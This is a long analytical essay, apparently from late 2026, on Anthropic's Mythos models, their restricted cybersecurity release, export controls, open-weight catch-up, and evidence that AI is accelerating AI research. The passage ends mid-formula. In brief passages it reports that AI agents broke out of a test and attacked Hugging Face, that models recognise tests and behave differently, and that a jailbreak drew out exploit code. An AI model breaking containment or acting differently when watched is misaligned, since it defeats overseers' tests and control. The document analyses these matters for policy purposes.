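METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour figure lies outside that interval, so the result does not support it. But the result does not rule out a horizon much longer than 16 hours, because METR's tasks could not measure such a strong model reliably and the final version may have been better.

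METR's result does not show a break in the trend either. An increase from 12 to 16 hours in 61 days implies a doubling time of 147 days, slightly longer than in METR's trend since 2023. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview. METR could not have detected a five-month jump with measurements this imprecise, so the case for one depends on Anthropic's index.

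### What could explain the jump

Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, and the index cannot precisely place a model that does well on nearly all of them. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the result depends on individual tests, but not whether most of the tests share a bias. If Anthropic had concentrated on skills that its private benchmarks measure, every recalculation would overstate the gain. Naam converted the score to Epoch AI's public scale and found a smaller jump, although *Over eight months of progress in two* points to a possible mistake in the conversion.

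Noise probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because scores rose on separate tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 80.8% for Opus 4.6 to 93.9%, which cut failures by two-thirds. On a test of finding connections in very long texts, it rose from 38.7% to 80%. The old trend predicts a gain of only about 2 points on the AECI in 61 days. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because Anthropic's stress tests changed the size of the upward bend considerably. Anthropic also warned that the bend might not continue.

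A company that has fallen behind can improve faster than its own trend by catching up with rivals, without moving the field forward. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counts 18 comparisons in the system card and finds Mythos Preview ahead of the best public competitor on 17, with a median lead of 13.1 points where it led. A model that had only caught up would not have such a lead. Catching up may still explain part of the gain on some tests. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had been ahead of Opus 4.6 at computer tasks done through a text terminal, while Opus 4.6 already led on expert-level exam questions and long texts. All of these figures come from Anthropic, and they exclude its rivals' unreleased models.

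**A larger training run.** Greenblatt guessed, based on Anthropic's total computing supply, that the company trained Mythos Preview with about 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's law. He expected bigger or better pretraining to be the main cause of the improvement in both Mythos Preview and the model OpenAI was preparing. Leaked information described a new class of Anthropic model, larger than Opus.

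This explanation fits the results for Opus 4.7, since a smaller model announced nine days later would not benefit from greater size. But according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, 10²⁷ operations is about what Epoch AI's long-term trend in training compute predicts for that date. A larger run can therefore explain a jump at Anthropic only if the company had previously trained below that trend, and outsiders do not know whether it had.

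Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to specific discoveries by its researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the discoveries are secret. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

The order of events supports part of this account, because Mythos Preview cannot have caused the progress that produced it. Any help from AI must have come from weaker models. Staff also made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research result by itself, but each contribution turned out to be smaller than they had thought, or different in kind. In some cases it had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

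Later models can help test these explanations. A single discovery or increase in size should raise the level of capability once and leave the slope of the trend much as before, while a feedback loop should keep the slope steep. Opus 4.7 is a poor test of a feedback loop because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, did not advance its capability frontier either, but that model also belonged to the smaller class.

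Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is a fairer comparison. In the nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic's frontier would have risen by nearly 12 more points at 67.4 points a year, or just over 2 at the old pace. Anthropic did not describe another leap, judging Mythos 5 to be on the expected trendline for AI research tasks and only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. This suggests a one-time jump, whether it came from a bigger model, a discovery or both. Publishing how much compute went into Mythos Preview and its predecessor would help to separate these causes.

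### Objections to the restriction

By June, a competing model had made the restriction seem excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

Equal benchmark scores are weak evidence of equal cyber ability, because two models could both solve every Cybench puzzle and still differ greatly. Models that differ modestly on one test can also differ hugely on another. Opus 4.6 was only 16 points behind Mythos Preview at reproducing known flaws, but it almost never turned one into a working attack. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi repeats a comparison from the newsletter Understanding AI, in which Opus is a butter knife and Mythos is a steak knife, though either will eventually cut a steak.

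Anthropic expected rivals to catch up, so the April decision would not be shown wrong even if GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in practice. A match would mean that rivals caught up in about two months, when Graham's shortest estimate had been six, and that defenders had much less time. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had told Platformer that open-weight models would be as good at finding flaws within about six months, and he considered the project "really necessary" for that reason.

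Anthropic may also have admitted so few customers to Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing power to serve more. Amodei has said that the company's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which it had not planned for, and a large model is expensive to run.

A shortage of capacity would not by itself explain why Anthropic restricted the model in the way it did. A company short of capacity can raise prices or limit each customer's usage, without restricting customers to cybersecurity work or checking their own security. Amodei has also said that holding the model back hurt Anthropic commercially, but a shortage would reduce that sacrifice, since the company could not have sold access it was unable to provide. Anthropic may have had both motives, and its behaviour in April does not distinguish between them. A similar decision when it had plenty of spare capacity would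 be stronger evidence of its commitment.

Other critics suspected a marketing campaign. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch with GPT-2's and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in it. The article argues that Anthropic had little to lose by creating excitement while it prepared a commercial product, as long as its model outperformed competitors. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, Om (2026) objects to the model's name because a myth is a story that people accept without checking.

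Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. Maintainers had repaired the flaws it described in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, and the published hashes committed it to many others. METR and Epoch AI had also tested the model before the announcement. But to judge the size of the threat, the public still had to rely heavily on Anthropic and on security companies, which benefit when people worry about attacks. Outsiders also still have to take on trust the most important claim about the trend, that human discoveries caused the jump.

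Anthropic's account of its own restraint also needs some care. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei cited a four-month delay for Mythos as evidence that the company puts safety first. In April, Graham had said that there was no formal plan for a general release of this version. These statements are compatible if the tests changed what Anthropic would otherwise have done, but only its internal plans from before 24 February could show how much it gave up. Evidence that Anthropic benefited from the attention would not settle whether the restriction was justified, because the danger could be real even if the publicity was good.

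One objection to the restricted release, whatever Anthropic's motives, is that it concentrated power. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, observed that a private company now held powerful ways to attack almost every well-known piece of software. The restriction kept that knowledge in few hands, gave some of the world's largest companies the first chance to protect themselves, and made the model's weights more attractive to thieves. A general release would hardly have been better, because it would have given attackers the same ability. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually run projects like Glasswing, but in October security teams were still applying to Anthropic for access.

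## From restricted to general release: what the delay bought

Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale on 9 June 2026, 63 days after announcing the restricted preview. It released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards and was open to anyone, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was limited to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed course, going in under three months from finding every existing safeguard inadequate to selling a public version.

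### What had changed by June

Anthropic justified the general release by pointing to its safeguards, not by arguing that the model had turned out to be less dangerous. At the launch, it wrote that models of this class "present significant risks", but that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the preceding month.

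The main safeguard was a new set of classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic with these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

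Tests before the launch were encouraging but incomplete. In a bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief first session. Fable 5 complied with none of another tester's harmful requests, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But each of these requests was a single message, and a serious attacker would keep trying over a long conversation.

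It is hard to tell what result persuaded Anthropic that the safeguards were ready, because it never published a pass mark. Eighteen days before the launch, it still considered every company's safeguards inadequate, including its own. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic product manager who attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. It also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier.

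### The export-control order

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

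The government cited national security. Its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared people could get around the models' safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

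Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This suggests the Amazon technique did not unlock any ability specific to Mythos-class models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the comparison is simple enough for others to repeat.

The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

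The order cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a weakness in safeguards that Anthropic had deliberately removed for those users. The government restored the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if vetting users matters more than blocking requests.

Two days before the order, Amodei had proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models, but Anthropic objected that this order lacked the transparent legal process it had in mind. The government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much more work an attacker must do, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique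 would score low on the first criterion.

### How long was the head start?

A restricted release gives defenders an advantage only until attackers have the same capability:

head start = date attackers first have equal capability − date defenders got access.

Attackers get the capability on the earliest of four dates: when the developer releases the model without effective safeguards, when a rival releases an equally capable model that attackers can use, when an open-weight model catches up, and when someone steals the weights. Theft is the hardest to date because a thief has good reason to keep it secret. The table counts from 7 April, when Anthropic announced access for the first partners.

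| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Did it end the head start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on general sale | 30 April at the latest | 23 | If attackers could get past OpenAI's safeguards |
| Fable 5 on general sale | 9 June | 63 | If attackers could get past Anthropic's safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 weights public | About 28 August | About 143 | If it equals Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro weights public | November | 208–237 | Yes, by AISI's tests |

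AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a long simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. AISI's comparison does not show how easily a criminal could get GPT-5.5 to carry out such attacks. Against attackers who could do so, the partners' head start was at most 23 days, and Anthropic could not have extended it by anything it did with its own model.

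Open-weight models give a firmer date for general access, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability had "developed faster than we expected". The company had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training, so a limit on pretraining alone would not have caught the change.

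Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview depends on the test. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (eWeek) reports a CyberGym score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. The difference is small enough to be chance, and CyberGym mostly measures how well a model reproduces known flaws, which in April was a poor guide to attack skills. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a more informative test, in which Epoch AI staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it.

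The latest match is better documented. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, calls Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the first open-weight model to reach that level. Martin (2026) reports the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. A model with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least three times in ten attempts, so these results don't distinguish the two models. Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and neither model completed the hardest one.

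The head start therefore lasted just under five months if GLM-5.3 was good enough, or seven to eight months if only Kimi was. In April, Stamos estimated about six months for open-weight models, which falls between the two.

### The open-weight lag

These dates fit the general pattern. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, but its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it lagged less in hacking than overall.

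AISI warned that these results did not show whether open-weight models could repeat Mythos Preview's leap. Z.ai seems to have come close within two months. GLM-5.2 arrived 131 days after Opus 4.6, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the models in each pair are roughly equal, the lag stayed about the same despite that leap.

The lag in months has shortened, but a rough comparison suggests that open-weight models remain about as far behind in ability as before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months as estimated in November 2025, and every 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026. The earlier lag of 6 to 10 months is 0.75 to 1.25 doublings at the slower rate, and the later lag of 4 to 7 months is 0.85 to 1.5 doublings at the faster rate.

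Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. This lag measures how long ago the best models had the scores that open-weight models have now. Defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to reach the best models' current scores, and the two figures can differ after a sudden jump. At 14 points a year, the earlier pace of the best models, closing an 8-point gap would take about seven months.

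### What defenders did with the time

The companies that could repair their own software made good use of the model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This comparison is the closest the public evidence comes to a baseline, although Mozilla may also have put more effort into the later search. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that a Palo Alto Networks release included more than five times the usual number of fixes.

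Open-source software did much worse. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The table combines Anthropic's May update, the dashboard figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
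| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers released 532 fixes in the 164 days between these dates, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The dashboard may miss some fixes, and many of the flaws are minor. But the number of unfixed flaws known to Anthropic and the maintainers tripled while open-weight models were catching up.

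The bottleneck was human work. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed findings on to maintainers, plus another 3,225 without outside review. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Being able to change the code mattered more than having the strongest model to find its flaws. In three weeks that spring, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code, more than three times the number fixed in open-source code over the whole period.

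Releasing a fix does not protect people who haven't installed it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos-class models make the delay between release and installation more dangerous because they reduce the time and cost of building an attack.

Critics also question the quality of the findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, audited the public records about five months into the project. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The dashboard listed 421 fixes, but the detailed ledger showed 202, fewer than the 245 findings Anthropic had withdrawn. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to Anthropic's secrecy about the details and, in *Anthropic’s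 Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been fixed.

Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unfixed. The disputed severity ratings matter more, because they suggest the head start led to fewer important fixes than the headline numbers imply. Around the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due for release, even the higher count of fixes was less than 2% of the possible flaws Anthropic had found.

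### Restricted access becomes permanent

General release made most uses of Mythos-class models public, but their full hacking ability is still restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model sold only to vetted organisations, alongside Fable 5.2, its public version. Security professionals can apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which began by May 2026 and also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that both companies require organisations to register for the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

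These programmes renew the head start with each model. Attackers may now be able to download an equivalent of Mythos 5, but not of Mythos 5.2. Even approved users face some limits. Martin reports that in December Anthropic decided to block all customers from using Claude to break encryption.

Z.ai adopted parts of the same approach. Baptista and Chen report that the company first gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners and planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. They quote a commentator who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying the release of a model's weights for safety reasons. Z.ai can enforce such limits on its own service but not on anyone who has downloaded the weights, so the delay gave defenders two more weeks but no lasting control.

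Google also initially restricted Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked it first in October 2026, while access was still limited. Restricted access does not by itself indicate a safety decision, because developers also limit access to test new models.

### Who gains and who loses

The length of the head start depended on when an organisation joined Glasswing. The roughly 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights were due, while the earliest members had 143. They joined 33 days after GPT-5.5 became generally available, so by that measure they had no head start. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the project then reached more than fifteen countries. Hospitals and small companies outside the project benefited only after installing fixes from their suppliers.

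Anthropic chose the first partners, and after 12 June the US government decided which of them could return. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Unlike a company, a government can answer to voters for such choices, but it also has reason to protect its own country's organisations first.

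People who are not approved may turn to open-weight models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic later spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow more harmless research.

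Restriction can also benefit the developer. Partners whose credits had run out paid two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as for Mythos 5 two months later. Restricting access also kept the preview's answers away from most competitors who might have used them for distillation. Neither fact shows that profit was the motive.

In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) applies a broader version of this argument to slowing development. He accepts that Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" is sincere, but argues that a slower pace would also suit the leading developers commercially. Models have improved so quickly that the companies face several "overhangs", which a slowdown would give them time to reduce. For example, a company whose models have more capabilities than its customers know how to use could build better products around those models instead of paying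 to train the next one.

Thompson's point is a good reason not to treat a developer's restraint as proof of sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the restraint is harmful. The point applies less well to the April restriction, which kept an already trained model from paying customers. The developer's commercial interest still makes outside evidence more important, such as published counts of repairs and a fixed date or condition for ending the restriction.

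### The case for a temporary buffer

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives a reason to accept some of these drawbacks for a while. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that once one developer reaches a dangerous capability, almost anyone will eventually be able to afford it, and that preventing this forever would require increasingly intrusive controls. She proposes treating the time before the capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and using it to strengthen defences.

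On this view, the value of Glasswing depends on how people used the delay, and much of that time went into finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. At least in open-source software, more money for maintainers would probably have done more good than more credits for finding flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, so defenders have another chance to use the time differently.

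Events after the release of GLM-5.3's weights do not settle how useful the buffer was. In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April, because more than a month with GLM-5.3 had brought little visible change. Later that month, a wave of critical flaws came to light, including one in the software-development platform GitLab, and some people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert largely kept his view that AI was accelerating an existing problem, but became less comfortable with the word "fine".

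The quiet weeks may mean that the April warnings were exaggerated, or that the repairs since April had helped. The October wave is also ambiguous, because defenders as well as attackers find and disclose flaws. Separating these explanations would require evidence about which models attackers used and which targets had already installed fixes.

A buffer of this kind also assumes that the developer and its vetted partners can use the model safely. On 24 November, Axios reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted this was true of their strongest unreleased models. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarises the report, which drew on more than 20 interviews. Some people were confident that humans could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause the training of new ones. The interviews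 don't show how common either view was.

Researchers at the companies said that current models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. Vetting customers would not solve this problem, and a longer delay before release would help only if the developers could find tests that their models do not recognise.

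## The threshold for AI speeding up AI research

Most capability thresholds describe what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also be met by how fast its models improve. A developer whose models improved at a constant exponential rate would never meet that part of the threshold, however capable the models became.

The threshold is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways. One is full replacement, meaning that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that:

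- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations;
- automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute, so that progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

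Let A be the logarithm of effective compute, or a score like the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. The first condition is then

A′(now) ≥ 2 × A′(baseline),

where A′ is the gain per year. Doubling the slope squares the yearly growth factor, which is why Anthropic's example goes from 9-fold growth to 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

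The pace of AI progress is harder to measure than the level of capability. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's record-setting models had been gaining 13.6 points a year on the AECI. The difference between 1.9 times that pace and twice that pace is only 1.4 points after a year, and Anthropic had treated a deviation of 1.0 point for Claude Opus 4.7 as normal variation. Such data can't show exactly when the pace has doubled, so judging whether the threshold has been crossed depends heavily on how one interprets "expects" and "plausibly".

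### METR's reviews of the risk reports

In May 2026 METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model, which had a small sample and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

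METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The "dramatic acceleration" condition covers that possibility. But outsiders could hardly have checked for such acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on private evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

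The August risk report covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

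METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, so "less than 2" was accurate but misleading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

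### The November assessment

METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing around 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, which the team did not try itself. The main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

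That comparison is demanding because the baseline period was already fast. Epoch AI's fit to its public index had shown the rate of progress nearly doubling in about April 2024. The table lists METR's estimates, as given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and an earlier figure from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

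| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| AECI, before adding the latest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| AECI, with those models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

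The figure for all developers is 1.4, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The policy doesn't specify whether "the pace of AI progress" means the pace of Anthropic's own models or of the whole field. Anthropic's figure is so close to a doubling that the difference hardly matters, but the field's is well short of one.

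METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. That would be enough, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic likewise attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, in an explanation quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. A jump produced by human research steepens the measured curve for a while without bringing Anthropic closer to the threshold.

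Readers cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is believable, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would help a rival. But the redactions leave the public with the AECI trend, which depends on benchmarks that the newest models are starting to max out, and people have to trust METR about the rest.

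The result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Met by the company, but not by Mythos 5.2

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn and had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

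The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, gives Anthropic's view that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, because the card assesses one model and the filing assesses the company's rate of progress, which can't be measured from a single model. Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Under the acceleration condition, Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it expects a doubling that its released models do not yet show.

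Anthropic had good reason to include expectations, since most measurements of progress lag behind the research. Suppose the pace rises steadily over a year from 1.3 times the baseline to 2.5 times. The average for the year is 1.9, just below the threshold of 2, but the pace at the end of the year is well above it. If Anthropic waited for the average to reach 2, it would act months late.

But an expectation is even harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and that its forecasts for future models were among the material METR could not describe.

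Anthropic can keep training models after the threshold is met. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its models' alignment systematically. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, which includes a strong argument that not even a top-tier state could steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe, and that malicious insiders with full access would get no significant help either. Anthropic also warns that AI may by this stage be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments, so developers would have to consider whether their models had manipulated the evidence.

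### How much research agents can do

A company can also track how much of its research its agents do. This measures the work people no longer have to do, which is only loosely related to the resulting progress that Anthropic's threshold concerns.

Suppose agents complete half of a company's research tasks unaided. If those tasks took no human time, the company would finish all its research tasks twice as fast. The real gain would be smaller if people spent time checking the agents' work, but it could be larger if agents also ran experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. A tenfold speedup would require agents to do 90% of the work.

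Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers produce eight times as much code as before. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code is as good as before and no more verbose. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Research speeds up less than coding because researchers also do other work. If coding took 60% of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, the whole job would go about 2.1 times as fast (1/(0.4 + 0.6/8)).

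### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from the measured result to the help that must have produced it. She argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence, but she concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

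**Training compute keeps growing at its old rate.** Capability, measured as effective compute, is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a 3-fold gain a year, or 9-fold together. Doubling the pace requires 81-fold growth. If compute still contributes only 3-fold, algorithms must contribute 27-fold, which is 3³, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. In general, if compute is responsible for a share s of the old progress on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

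(2 − s)/(1 − s).

This is 3 when s is one half and 2.5 when s is one third. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

**Labour and experiments matter equally.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

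algorithmic progress = k × √(labour × experiment compute),

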